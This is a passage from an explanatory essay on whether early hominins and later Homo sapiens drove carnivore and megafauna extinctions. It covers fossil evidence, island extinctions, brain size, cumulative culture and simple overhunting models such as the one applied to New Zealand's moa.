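The archaeological evidence for stealing is weak, at least for later hominins. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2021), in *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic*, studied cut marks on bones from three sites at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, about 1.84 million years old. They also used stone tools to butcher whole deer and sheep, and zebras, wildebeest and warthogs that lions had already fed on. The cut marks on the two sets fall in different places because whole carcasses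 still have the meat that lions would have stripped. Machine-learning programs trained on both sets mostly matched the Olduvai bones with the whole carcasses. One program put the probability of that match at 87–93%, although this fell to 51–63% when the team trained it on artificially varied data.

Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues conclude that these hominins hunted. Marks on a carcass would presumably look similar if hominins had taken it from a lion before the lion had eaten much, so the marks don't entirely rule out theft. Hunting would also have taken food from large carnivores, and Faurby and colleagues expect it to produce the same pattern of extinction as theft. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo*, a related study of bones from the same period, also suggests that regular hunting could have put pressure on other predators.

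The case that hominins contributed to the earliest carnivore losses depends on the model. Faurby and colleagues tested versions in which brain size affected extinction only after a certain date, such as the spread of stone tools by 2.6 million years ago. Versions without a starting date did better, by a log Bayes factor of at least 2.29, and the researchers infer that hominins affected carnivores from about four million years ago. That inference is shaky because average brain size changed little before about 2.5 million years ago, so both versions predict a nearly constant extinction rate until then. The Bayes factor may favour the version without a starting date because it has one fewer quantity to estimate.

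### The largest herbivores

The largest African herbivores also declined, but probably too early for hominins to have started it. *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2018) examined East African herbivore communities from the last seven million years and found that megaherbivores, plant-eaters weighing more than a tonne, declined steadily from about 4.6 million years ago. That is more than a million years before the oldest known stone tools, which are about 3.3 million years old.

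They attribute the decline to the spread of grassland. Tropical grasses cope better than trees when carbon dioxide is scarce, and many of the lost species ate leaves from trees, according to ASU News' *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018). The ecologist Chris Johnson called this "pretty convincing" in Cosmos' *Ancient African extinctions*, but added that carnivores are the better place to look for the effects of early hominins. That is fair, because hominins that could not kill elephants might still have taken kills from sabertooths.

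The decline of giant herbivores could also have starved their predators, even if hominins played no part. Faurby and colleagues think this is unlikely because chemical and anatomical evidence suggests that sabertooths mostly ate medium-sized herbivores.

A newer paper, *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026), extends the climate explanation to herbivores of every size. The team, which included Silvestro from the carnivore study, modelled 396 species of African hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. They found that aridity, measured by the dust that wind had carried into the sea, was the best predictor of extinction and was associated with a threefold rise in the extinction rate. They also included time as a predictor, to guard against mistaking a steady trend for a cause. Scrambling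 the aridity figures reduced the model's fit about nine times as much as scrambling time did.

Giant herbivores declined mainly because too few new species evolved to replace those that went extinct, not because they died out faster than other herbivores. At the driest times, species under 45 kg went extinct at a rate about 15% higher than species over a tonne, but they also produced new species 2.2 times as fast. Cantalapiedra and colleagues conclude that human predation may have contributed to some extinctions but did not cause the widespread loss.

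But their model included no measure of hominins. Brains were growing while Africa dried out, so the model could have attributed part of any hominin effect to aridity. The carnivore study could have made the opposite error, attributing part of any climate effect to brain size. Hauffe, Cantalapiedra and Silvestro (2024), in *Trait-mediated speciation and human-driven extinctions in proboscideans*, used a similar kind of model and did attribute extinctions among elephants and their relatives to humans. For the start of the megaherbivore decline, the timing is stronger evidence than either model, because no hominin alive then could plausibly have hunted such animals.

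### Gaps in the fossil record

Faith and Rowan returned to the subject with other colleagues in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens* (2020), which also covers carnivores. They conclude that there is "no compelling empirical evidence" of such early hominin impacts. They argue that the case for these impacts depends on faulty data analysis, and that it looks much weaker when the extinctions are considered alongside long-term changes in evolution, ecology and environment.

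Uneven sampling of the fossil record can make species appear to have died out when they did not. Suppose the same ten species live through two periods. Palaeontologists find all ten at twenty sites from the first period, but only four at the two sites they have from the second. Six species then seem to have died out at the end of the first period, and the extinction rate looks highest in the period with the most sites.

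This is a serious problem for raw counts, but it applies less directly to the analysis by Faurby and colleagues, because PyRate estimates how often species leave fossils and allows for species surviving after their last known fossil. A general shortage of sites should also make small carnivores seem to die out, but the team found no rise in the extinction rate of small carnivores. However, small bones are easy to miss unless excavators sieve the soil, which they have done at only a few sites, so a real rise could have gone unnoticed.

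The correction relies on 279 occurrences, about three per species, which is not much for estimating how long each species survived. Werdelin and Lewis stopped their fossil comparison at 1.5 million years ago because the East African carnivore record is much poorer after that. Yet hominin brains kept growing for most of the time since then, and the model puts its highest extinction rates in that period. Poor sampling therefore makes the estimated link with brain size less certain, but the decline from 19 large carnivores to six today is too large to be explained by missing fossils.

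### What brain size stands for

Even if hominins caused many of these extinctions, brain volume is an imperfect measure of their intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, is associated with stone tools although its brain was only about the size of a chimpanzee's. Bodies also grew during hominin evolution, but Faurby and colleagues used total brain volume rather than brain size relative to body size. They averaged it across *Homo* and two earlier genera, *Ardipithecus* and *Australopithecus*, which probably ate less meat.

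Diet is harder still to separate from brain size. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* notes that the marked growth of hominin brains after two million years ago coincided with evidence that hominins were eating large amounts of meat. Brains need a lot of energy, and more meat may have supplied it. Some of the causation may even have run from carnivore loss to diet, with hominins getting more meat because a drier climate had already reduced the number of competing carnivores.

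Hominins' tools and numbers changed as well. Faurby and colleagues propose that better cognition led to a wider diet and better tools, which supported more hominins, who left less meat for other predators. These steps are mediators, and separating their effects would require measuring each of them. But nobody has a reliable count of hominins over four million years, and if brain size is a model's only measure of hominins, its estimated effect will include any effects of diet, tools and numbers.

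Group size may have mattered as much as brain size. In *Computer simulation of scavenging by hominins and giant hyenas*, a 2023 study of Europe about a million years ago, simulated hominins usually competed successfully with giant hyenas for sabertooth kills. They failed only when they foraged in very small groups, in a poor environment with few or moderate numbers of sabertooths. The simulated hominins lived entirely by scavenging, which the study describes as unrealistic, but the results show how hominins with the same brains could succeed or fail depending on the size of their group.

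Hominins very probably competed with large carnivores once they were butchering whole carcasses, and they may well have helped drive some species extinct after two million years ago. The case for any earlier effect is weak. The African record also can't separate the effect of cognition from the effects of diet, tools and population size, because they all changed together. A better test would need a period in which brain size stayed the same while the other factors kept changing.

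## Extinctions after Homo sapiens spread, with brain size unchanged

The last 50,000 years come close to being such a period. The human brain did not grow noticeably, while tools, population size and ways of getting food changed enormously. *Homo sapiens* had evolved in Africa by about 300,000 years ago but did most of its spreading much later, first to Australia, then to the Americas, and finally to nearly every habitable island.

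If cognition alone determined how many species people destroy, the extinction rate in each place should have risen when people arrived and then stayed level. Andermann and colleagues found that the worldwide rate for mammals rose four times: between about 64,000 and 32,000 years ago, between 16,000 and 9,500, between 2,300 and 600, and between 180 and 120 years ago. The earlier rises might mean only that equally destructive people had reached new land, so we need to compare particular places, rather than rely on worldwide figures, to tell whether people became more destructive.

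### Which animals disappeared

Most of the species that died out were megafauna, usually defined as animals above about 45 kg. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, 46 were extinct by the year 1000. Very few mammal species under 10 kg disappeared from the continents, and plants, insects and sea animals were little affected.

The losses also differed greatly between continents. In a widely cited 2006 review, Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky counted how many genera (groups of closely related species) of megafauna each continent had lost.

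| Continent | Hominins there before *Homo sapiens* | Main period of losses (years ago) | Genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | none | 60,000–40,000 | 88% |
| South America | none | 20,000–5,000 | 83% |
| North America | none | 20,000–5,000 | 72% |
| Eurasia | for about two million years | 60,000–5,000 | 36% |
| Africa | throughout | scattered | 18% |

Australia lost every land animal that typically weighed more than 50 kg, including *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed over two tonnes. The Americas lost their mammoths, mastodons, ground sloths, horses and sabertooths. Africa lost a giant buffalo, a giant warthog and one of its elephant species, but kept other elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes.

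### Humans or climate

Researchers have argued for two centuries about what caused the extinctions. The argument that humans caused them starts from the dates in the table, since most of the losses in Australia and the Americas came around or after the time people arrived.

Large animals had also survived many earlier climate changes. Ice ages had recurred roughly every 100,000 years for about a million years, and several had larger ice sheets than the last one. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared from both. Earlier cold periods did cause extinctions, but in groups such as European trees and Atlantic shellfish.

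Mud from lake beds gives more precise dates for some declines. The spores of certain fungi have to pass through the gut of a plant-eating animal, so the number of spores in each layer of mud gives a rough idea of how much dung there was. In eastern North America the spores became scarce between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. At a site in Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. Mastodon tusks are also evidence against climate as the cause. Their layers, which are like tree rings, show that mastodons were maturing at younger ages during their last thousand years, whereas hungry animals usually mature later.

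The case for climate is strongest for particular places and species. One example is Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea when seas were lower. *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* describes fossils from a site in north-eastern Australia where many large species were still alive about 40,000 years ago. People had reached Sahul at least 50,000 years ago and perhaps 65,000, most likely from the north-west. If they had quickly wiped out the large animals they met, those in the north should have disappeared first. The study instead links the losses to a long decline in water and vegetation. It also reports that no site has been found in Sahul where people killed or butchered megafauna.

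Swift, Bunce and colleagues (2019), in *Micro Methods for Megafauna*, argue that researchers should look for a separate explanation for each species. In Alaska and the Yukon, bison, moose and wapiti increased before and during the arrival of people, while horses and mammoths declined. Better dating can also overturn an explanation. New radiocarbon dates moved the disappearance of western camels from the far north-west of North America back to about 50,000 years ago, some 30,000 years before people arrived, so people could not have caused that local loss. The camels survived further south, where they may have met people.

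Much of this evidence is compatible with humans having slowly caused the extinctions. A long overlap between people and large animals is evidence against a sudden slaughter, but it fits with light hunting that killed slightly more animals each year than were born. The lack of kill sites in Australia is a real gap in the evidence, although archaeologists have found few sites of any kind from that period.

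*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 to measure how divided the field is over extinctions in the late Quaternary, roughly the last 129,000 years. Of these papers, 23% attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23% mainly to climate, and 20% to a mixture of the two. A third gave no main cause. The results varied considerably by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers attributed the extinctions to humans and 17% to climate, while in journals about the Quaternary, 15% attributed them to humans and 31% to climate. Most archaeology papers supported neither humans nor climate as the main cause.

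Among papers that chose one of the three explanations, the share favouring climate fell from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years, with most of the difference going to mixed explanations. These shares are not weighted by the strength of the evidence, and a group that publishes often is counted many times. The split by scale is more informative. Humans are the favoured explanation in the overwhelming majority of worldwide studies, while climate is favoured in most studies of Eurasia and the Arctic. Both could be right, since a change in climate may well have killed off a particular herd in Siberia without explaining why Australia and the Americas lost their largest animals at such different times. People were very probably the main cause of the worldwide pattern, with climate determining when and where some of the species disappeared.

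### Why Africa lost least

People have lived longest in Africa, and the usual explanation for the low figure there is that African animals had time to adapt. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* sorts the world's regions by how long their animals had lived alongside hominins. African animals first met hominins when hominins were still poor hunters, and evolved alongside them as their hunting improved. Southern Asia and much of Europe also had early hominins, and later Neanderthals and Denisovans. Animals in Australia and the Americas met no hominins until modern humans arrived, probably with spears and fire. The losses in the table increase in the same order.

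An animal that has never met a human hunter may not run away. In the Galápagos Islands in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Nobody knows how African elephants or buffalo adapted to hunters, but they may have become warier or begun to breed at a younger age.

It is also possible that Africa had already lost its most vulnerable species. The largest tortoises, which are easy to catch and slow to breed, disappeared first from Africa, then mainland Eurasia, then Australia and the Americas, and last from remote islands. Disease may also have helped African species survive, since parasites that had evolved alongside hominins there would have kept human numbers down.

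On any of these explanations, people with the same brains did very different amounts of damage depending on where they lived. This counts against the idea that cognition alone determines destruction. Technology alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, since the first Australians had no bows, farms or dogs, and Australia lost the most. Simple weapons were apparently enough against slow-breeding animals with no fear of people.

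### Islands settled early and late

Islands allow a comparison between early settlers and later ones. *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival* (Louys, Braje and colleagues, 2021) uses records from the islands that hominins reached during the Pleistocene and that have lost at least one species. The records cover 32 island groups, according to Live Science's *Hobbits and other early humans not 'destructive agents' of extinction, scientists find*. For each extinct mammal, bird and reptile, the paper compares the last known date of the species with the date people arrived. It counts the extinction and the arrival as possibly connected if these dates are no more than 5,000 years apart, which is a generous limit.

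Among the oceanic islands, those with no recent land bridge to a continent, only Cyprus and the small Japanese island of Kume lost all their recorded extinct species soon after people arrived. On other islands, the extinctions only partly matched human arrival. Two kinds of mammoth and a vole disappeared from California's Channel Islands at about the time people arrived, but the settlers lived on seafood and left no sign of hunting mammoths. On Flores, several birds, a small relative of the elephant and *Homo floresiensis* vanished at around the time modern humans arrived, but a volcano also erupted then. Most other losses came too early or too late to match human arrival. For hominins before *Homo sapiens*, Louys and colleagues found at most seven extinctions, on three islands, that might match the hominins' arrival.

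Human arrivals during the Holocene, the last 11,700 years, had very different results. New Zealand lost all its moa (giant flightless birds) and at least 25 other vertebrate species within about 200 years. On average, Pacific islands lost almost half their bird species after people settled them. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* reports that Rapa Nui (Easter Island) lost all its native forest, and that Hawaii, which Polynesians settled in the early 1200s, lost more of its native birds than New Zealand did.

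The later settlers belonged to the same species as the people who reached Timor 46,000 years ago, but they lived differently. Many earlier islanders had lived mainly on fish and shellfish. Polynesians crossed the open ocean in sailing canoes with crops and animals, and they burned forest to make gardens. The rats that came with them ate eggs and seeds. Louys and colleagues attribute the later extinctions to seafaring, land clearance, introduced animals, denser populations and better hunting technology. When Live Science asked Ross MacPhee, one of Louys's co-authors, why modern humans do so much more harm than early hominins, he answered "Culture, culture, culture". *Scientists’ warning – The outstanding biodiversity of islands is in peril* (Fernández-Palacios, Kreft and colleagues, 2021) adds political organisation to Louys's list of causes.

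The islands also differed, which weakens the comparison. People in the Pleistocene could reach only islands fairly close to a continent, where many animals already lived with predators. The islands that stayed uninhabited until the Holocene tended to be remote, with flightless birds and few or no land mammals. If the first settlers of Timor had landed in New Zealand, they might have wiped out the moa too.

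A few islands offer a fairer test because people lived on them for a long time. On Miyako, in southern Japan, a native deer survived the arrival of people and disappeared only when people later brought in pigs. The prey and the island stayed the same while the husbandry changed. On neighbouring Okinawa, wild boar shrank under heavy hunting until about 6,000 years ago, when people turned to shellfish and the boar grew larger again. These are only two cases, but they are better evidence for the effect of technique than a comparison of Timor with New Zealand.

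The dates are also weak, because most of the extinct species have no directly dated bones. Louys and colleagues treated missing dates as a lack of support for a connection, so their method would miss many real extinctions. The palaeontologist Julian Hume, who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that islands preserve fossils badly, especially those of small animals, and that butchered bones are rare.

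People without farms also did great harm in some cases. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* links the arrival of hunter-gatherers in the Mediterranean to the loss of 88.9% of the mammals found only on its islands, at the end of the last ice age. Rising seas and a warming climate may have contributed.

*Dwarfism and gigantism drive human-mediated extinctions on islands* (Rozzi, Lomolino and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Louys and colleagues more directly. Rozzi and colleagues modelled island mammal extinctions over the last 23 million years and found that the presence of *Homo sapiens* raised the extinction rate about 17-fold, with a plausible range from 6 to 43. The best estimate for earlier hominins was a doubling, but the range included no effect.

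The two studies measure different things. Rozzi's model counts a species that died out 20,000 years after people arrived towards the human effect, but Louys and colleagues would call it unconnected. Rozzi's figure is also an average that includes the islands people reached in the Holocene, where the losses were worst. In the same model, the extinction rate rose in steps about 100,000, 16,000 and 2,000 years ago. It was 17 times its starting level after the first step and more than 88 times after the last, so by this estimate extinction on islands became about five times as fast between the two.

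The first step is also hard to attribute to *Homo sapiens*, because it came before the species reached the islands of South-East and East Asia. Still, in both studies the greatest damage came late. Some of that increase is due to the remoteness of the last islands people reached, but nobody has worked out how much.

### Brain size over the last 50,000 years

The comparison of early and late islanders assumes that they had similar minds, and brain size gives some support for this. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) reports an average brain volume of 1,499 ml for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, which began in Eurasia about 45,000 years ago. The average today is around 1,350 ml, so there is no sign that brains have grown since then.

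Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, reports that brains grew between about 700,000 and 10,000 years ago. But the analysis groups skulls into blocks of 100,000 years, and one block covers the entire spread to Australia and the Americas, so all the growth could have happened before that spread.

Several researchers think that brains have shrunk since the last ice age. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100–150 ml, over the last 10,000 years. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues dated it to only 3,000 years ago, using change-point analysis, which finds when a trend changes, on nearly a thousand skulls. They suggested that people in complex societies needed smaller brains because they could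 rely on knowledge held by others, and compared this with the brains of ants that live in large colonies.

Other anthropologists dispute the result. More than half of the skulls come from the last hundred years, and only 23 come from the few thousand years around the supposed drop. Those 23 are from places as different as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. When the critics reanalysed the data, they found no clear change over the last 30,000 years. The date of 3,000 years ago is therefore doubtful. An older and more gradual fall is still plausible, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) accepts it as a finding to be explained. Bodies also became smaller, which could account for part of the fall.

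Whichever side is right, an increase in brain size can't explain why extinctions sped up, because brain size either stayed the same or fell.

However, brain size is a crude measure of cognition, which might have improved without brains getting bigger. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Thinking could have changed along with it. But the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians lived almost entirely apart from other populations for about 50,000 years, and children of any ancestry can learn to write software or fly a plane. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestors of all living people already had the necessary abilities. Improved cognition might then help explain why people left Africa and succeeded elsewhere, but it can't explain the extinctions in New Zealand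 700 years ago.

Neanderthals are another reason to doubt that brain size was decisive. Their brains averaged 1,415 ml in the figures cited by *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and 1,567 ml in ten of the later Neanderthals. They could kill elephants, yet they lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years without causing a loss of large animals like the one that followed. The same paper argues that modern humans thought differently, because they could combine mental symbols to imagine how the world might be. But Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, which could explain their lighter impact even if they thought the same way modern humans did.

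### How culture accumulates

If minds stayed much the same, the leading explanation for how humans went from reaching Timor to settling Hawaii is cumulative culture, which depends on people copying techniques and improving them.

A small calculation shows how much people can gain by copying one another. Suppose a good canoe depends on ten separate inventions, and anyone who knows the earlier ones has a 5% chance of making the next one in a lifetime. One person starting from nothing would need to make all ten. If the chances are independent, the probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. In a group of 100 people who copy one another, the chance that at least one of them makes the next invention is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Everyone in the next generation starts with that invention, so the group will probably have its canoe after about ten generations without anyone being more intelligent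 than before.

Groups can also lose what they have learned. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-western Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or make bows. They badly needed both, but even intelligent adults who had seen kayaks as children could not work out how to build one. The group went without kayaks and bows for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s and taught them how to make both.

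In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a group's size affects how much it can remember. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people made about two dozen kinds of tool, while people on the mainland made hundreds. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and caught fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both.

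In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but they vary, and now and then someone surpasses the model. The average change in skill per generation is

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like curve Henrich assumed for the copies.) Take a difficult skill with α = 9 and β = 1. With 4,000 learners the change is −9 + 0.577 + 8.294, or about −0.13, so the skill slowly decays. With 10,000 it is +0.79, and the skill improves. The break-even point is about 4,550 people. For an easier skill with α = 5 it is only 83, so a small group would keep its simple techniques and lose its difficult ones. Contact with other groups has the same effect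 as a larger N, because it gives learners more people to copy.

### Testing the effect of group size

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for this pattern in Oceania. They counted the types of fishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 tool types, Tonga had 17,500 people and 55 types, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 types. The correlation between the number of tool types and the logarithm of population is 0.86, and still 0.68 without Hawaii. Ten societies is a small sample, and the evidence on contact between islands is mixed. Yap, which had frequent contact with other islands, had 43 tool types, while the larger but more isolated Manus had 28. But the Trobriand Islands were also well connected and had only 19.

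Laboratory experiments can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, after showing them how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on them. The following year Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran chains of ten "generations" in which each person learned an image-editing task from the people before. Performance improved over the generations when people could learn from five predecessors, but not when they had only one.

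Other experiments had different results. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes, each after seeing planes by one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's work. People who saw more planes had better designs to copy, but they may have had trouble remembering them all and picking out the best.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the theory more broadly in 2016. They argued that the effect of population size depends on assuming that people copy the best performer in the whole group. If children learn mostly from their parents, a large population helps much less. They also pointed out that population is linked to tools in some farming societies, but that among hunter-gatherers the environment usually predicts toolkits better than population size does. Arctic peoples lived in small groups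 but had some of the most elaborate tools of any hunters, because they needed them to survive. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and wallabies were better food, not because they forgot how to fish.

Henrich and other supporters replied that the models work with several kinds of learning, and that a census of one tribe leaves out the neighbours its members learned from. The second point is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows how many people a hunter could learn from 20,000 years ago.

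Vaesen and colleagues doubt that population size explains how complicated a culture becomes, but hardly anyone disputes that culture accumulates. Many people developed sailing canoes, farming and the bow over many generations, and each let people with the same brains reach or kill more animals.

### Cognition as a threshold

Someone who thinks intelligence was the real cause can reply that only human minds could have built up such a culture. Cognition would then be a threshold that a species has to cross once, with later growth coming from culture alone. A constant can't explain changes over time, but it can still be necessary for them. For example, the number of books in a town may vary greatly with its wealth and its printers while everyone reads equally well, but there would be no books if nobody could read.

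Experiments with animals give this some support. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the last. After 30 hours only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and none of the monkeys ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who did well had taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees and monkeys did little of this.

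Two experiments from 2024 make the threshold less sharp. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a task that none of them solved in three months. When the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group to do it, 14 others learned by watching. Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, although none had solved it alone. So animals with smaller brains than ours can sometimes learn from others what they could not work out alone, but nobody has seen them make a long series of improvements, each built on the last.

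Humans also differ from other animals in their hands, language and willingness to cooperate, so their history can't show how much cognition would be enough without these other traits. Still, such a threshold would give cognition a real but limited part in the extinctions. It would help explain why humans and not chimpanzees settled the Pacific, but not why Hawaii lost so many more species than Timor or why the losses have sped up in the last two centuries. To explain those differences, one has to look at what people had learned to do and how many of them were doing it, which are hard to separate because each tends to increase the other.

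## Population and the arithmetic of overhunting

The simplest model of overhunting has one prey species and a fixed number of hunters, and it shows how technique and numbers work together. N is the number of prey animals, K is the largest number the land can feed, and r is the yearly rate at which the prey multiply when they are few and have plenty of food. Each of P hunters kills a fraction h of the prey per year. A better spear or a trained dog raises h. Then

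change in prey per year = rN(1 − N/K) − hPN

Here rN(1 − N/K) is natural growth, which slows as the land fills up, and hPN is the number killed. Dividing by N gives the change per animal, r(1 − N/K) − hP, which is always less than r − hP. So if hP is at least r, the prey decline at any population size and die out. If hP is less than r, they level off at K(1 − hP/r) animals.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose each hunter kills one animal in a thousand per year, so h = 0.001. A slow-breeding species with r = 0.05 can replace at most 5% of its numbers a year, and 50 hunters are enough to eliminate it. A fast-breeding species with r = 0.5 would need 500, and 50 hunters would cost it only a tenth of its numbers. (With exactly 50 hunters the slow breeders decline more and more gradually, and a sixth of them are left after a century. A few more hunters or a bad winter would finish them off.)

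The effect of hunting depends on technique multiplied by the number of hunters, so if better weapons triple h, 17 hunters can have the same effect as 50 did before. In the model, slow-breeding species die out first, even if hunters have no preference for them. Large mammals mostly breed slowly, which could explain why so many of the lost species were megafauna.

Bull, Blomberg and colleagues find a similar pattern today in *Threat intensification reshapes trait-response relationships in birds and mammals*. Where hunting affects less than half of a species' population, slow-breeding mammals such as elephants decline more than fast-breeding ones such as mice. Where it affects more than half, the difference disappears. That fits the model, because once hP is well above both values of r, the fast breeders die out too. The comparison is loose, though, because Bull and colleagues measure the share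 of a population exposed to hunting, not how many animals hunters kill.

### Why the hunters need other food

The model assumes that P stays the same while the prey disappear. If the hunters ate nothing else, they would starve or leave as the prey became scarce, hP would fall below r, and the surviving prey could recover. In *Megafauna extinction*, Bulte, Horan and Shogren (2006) argue that people at the end of the last ice age could have wiped out the mammoths and survived themselves only if they had something else to eat.

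The kind of food people had also mattered. The economist Bulte and colleagues, also economists, simulated households that divide their time between different kinds of work. Early farming supported more people, but it was also a better use of their time than searching for the last few mammoths, and in the simulations this was probably enough to save the megafauna. Small game had the opposite effect, because fast-breeding animals such as deer kept hunters fed and out in the country, where they killed a mammoth whenever they happened to meet one.

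Other sources of food can protect a rare species if hunters eat those instead. The Aleut people of Alaska ate everything from algae to sea lions and switched to other prey when a favourite became scarce, which gave the scarce species a chance to recover.

### Simulated extinctions

*Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell, 2026) uses a harsher version of the model, in which each person kills a fixed number of animals instead of a fixed fraction. A hundred people arrive among 100,000 camel-sized animals with r = 0.14. The human population grows by up to 1% a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each person kills 0.75 animals a year. The herd can replace at most rK/4 = 3,500 animals a year, which is how many about 4,700 people kill. The human population passes 4,700 after about 450 years, and the last animal dies 514 years after people arrived.

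When Surovell varied the simulation's settings at random, 9,910 of 10,000 runs ended in extinction. This is weak evidence that hunting caused the real extinctions, because the simulation uses a fixed catch, so people find the last hundred animals as easily as the first. Surovell also says that the simulation assumes extinction by hunting. Its purpose was to show how such an extinction would look to archaeologists.

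People would often seem to have arrived after their prey had died out, even though the two had lived together for five centuries. Surovell drew 30 dates at random from the simulated human sites and 30 from the simulated fossils, allowing for the loss of older remains. The oldest site overlapped with the youngest fossil in only about 43% of runs. The first settlers were few and left little behind, so the oldest site sampled typically dated from almost 500 years after they arrived. This could explain a gap of a few centuries between the last animals and the first people, but not the 30,000 years that separate western camels from people in the far north-west of North America.

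John Alroy's 2001 simulation of North America followed 41 species of large plant-eaters and a human population that grew slowly and hunted little. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, it correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species, or 78%, would survive. North America lost 72% of its megafauna genera, and if these 41 species died out in the same proportion, guessing that all of them would disappear would have been right for about 30. The simulation is therefore better evidence that light hunting could have been enough to cause the extinctions than that light hunting explains which species survived.

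Alroy told UC Santa Barbara that the extinctions took about 1,000 years, so people did not realise what they were doing until it was too late. A herd of a million that shrinks steadily to a single animal over that time loses about 1.4% a year, which would be hard to notice when numbers also rise and fall from year to year.

In South America, hunting technique and population may have changed together. People arrived there about 15,500 years ago, but *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* finds that the megafauna kept increasing until about 12,900 years ago. They declined after hunters appeared with a new kind of stone point, shaped like a fish's tail. The paper suggests that the earlier people ate many kinds of food and were too few to affect large animals, which in the model means that both h and P were low. However, archaeologists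 have found little direct evidence that people hunted the species that vanished, and the guanaco, a relative of the llama that was probably their main prey, survived.

### The moa

New Zealand is the best-documented case of a small population doing great damage. Polynesians settled there in the early 1300s, just after a volcanic eruption in 1314 whose ash helps to date the earliest sites. In 2014 Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated from the genes of living Māori that there were about 400 settlers. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* reports that they calculated a population of only about 1,500 at the height of moa hunting, or one person per 100 km², and no more than 2,000 when the birds died out. *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), however, gives 2,500 as the upper limit.

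Holdaway and colleagues think the moa lasted at most 120 years after people arrived, or about five moa generations. Some species may have survived for around 200 years in cold, high country that was hard to reach. Live Science's *Humans to Blame for Giant Bird's Extinction* describes a study of DNA from 281 moa specimens, which found no sign of decline in the 5,000 years before people arrived.

The model shows how so few people could do this. Suppose there were 60,000 moa with r = 0.05 (both numbers are invented). If 1,500 people each killed two birds a year, they would kill 3,000, or 5% of the moa, which is the most the population could ever replace in a year. The settlers also collected eggs and burned forest, which would have lowered r and K.

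Nobody counted these people, so the estimate assumes that the population grew from the first settlers to about 100,000 in the mid-1700s, when Europeans arrived. That requires average growth of about 1.3% a year, which gives roughly 1,450 people after a century. If the settlers multiplied faster while meat was plentiful, say by 2.5% a year, there would have been about 4,900, which is still only the population of a small town.

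The moa were part of a larger wave of losses. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that bird extinctions peaked around 1300 CE at about 160 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), as people first reached New Zealand, Hawaii and other islands of the eastern Pacific. The world then had around 400 million people, a twentieth of today's number, and very few of them lived on those islands. World population is a poor guide to how fast birds disappear, because a few hundred people in a place full of flightless birds can cause more extinctions than millions in a place that has already lost its vulnerable species.

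### Population against climate

Yet world population seems to predict mammal extinctions very well. Andermann and colleagues, whose population model matched the record of the last 126,000 years with 96% accuracy, assumed that

extinction rate = baseline × e^(γ × population)

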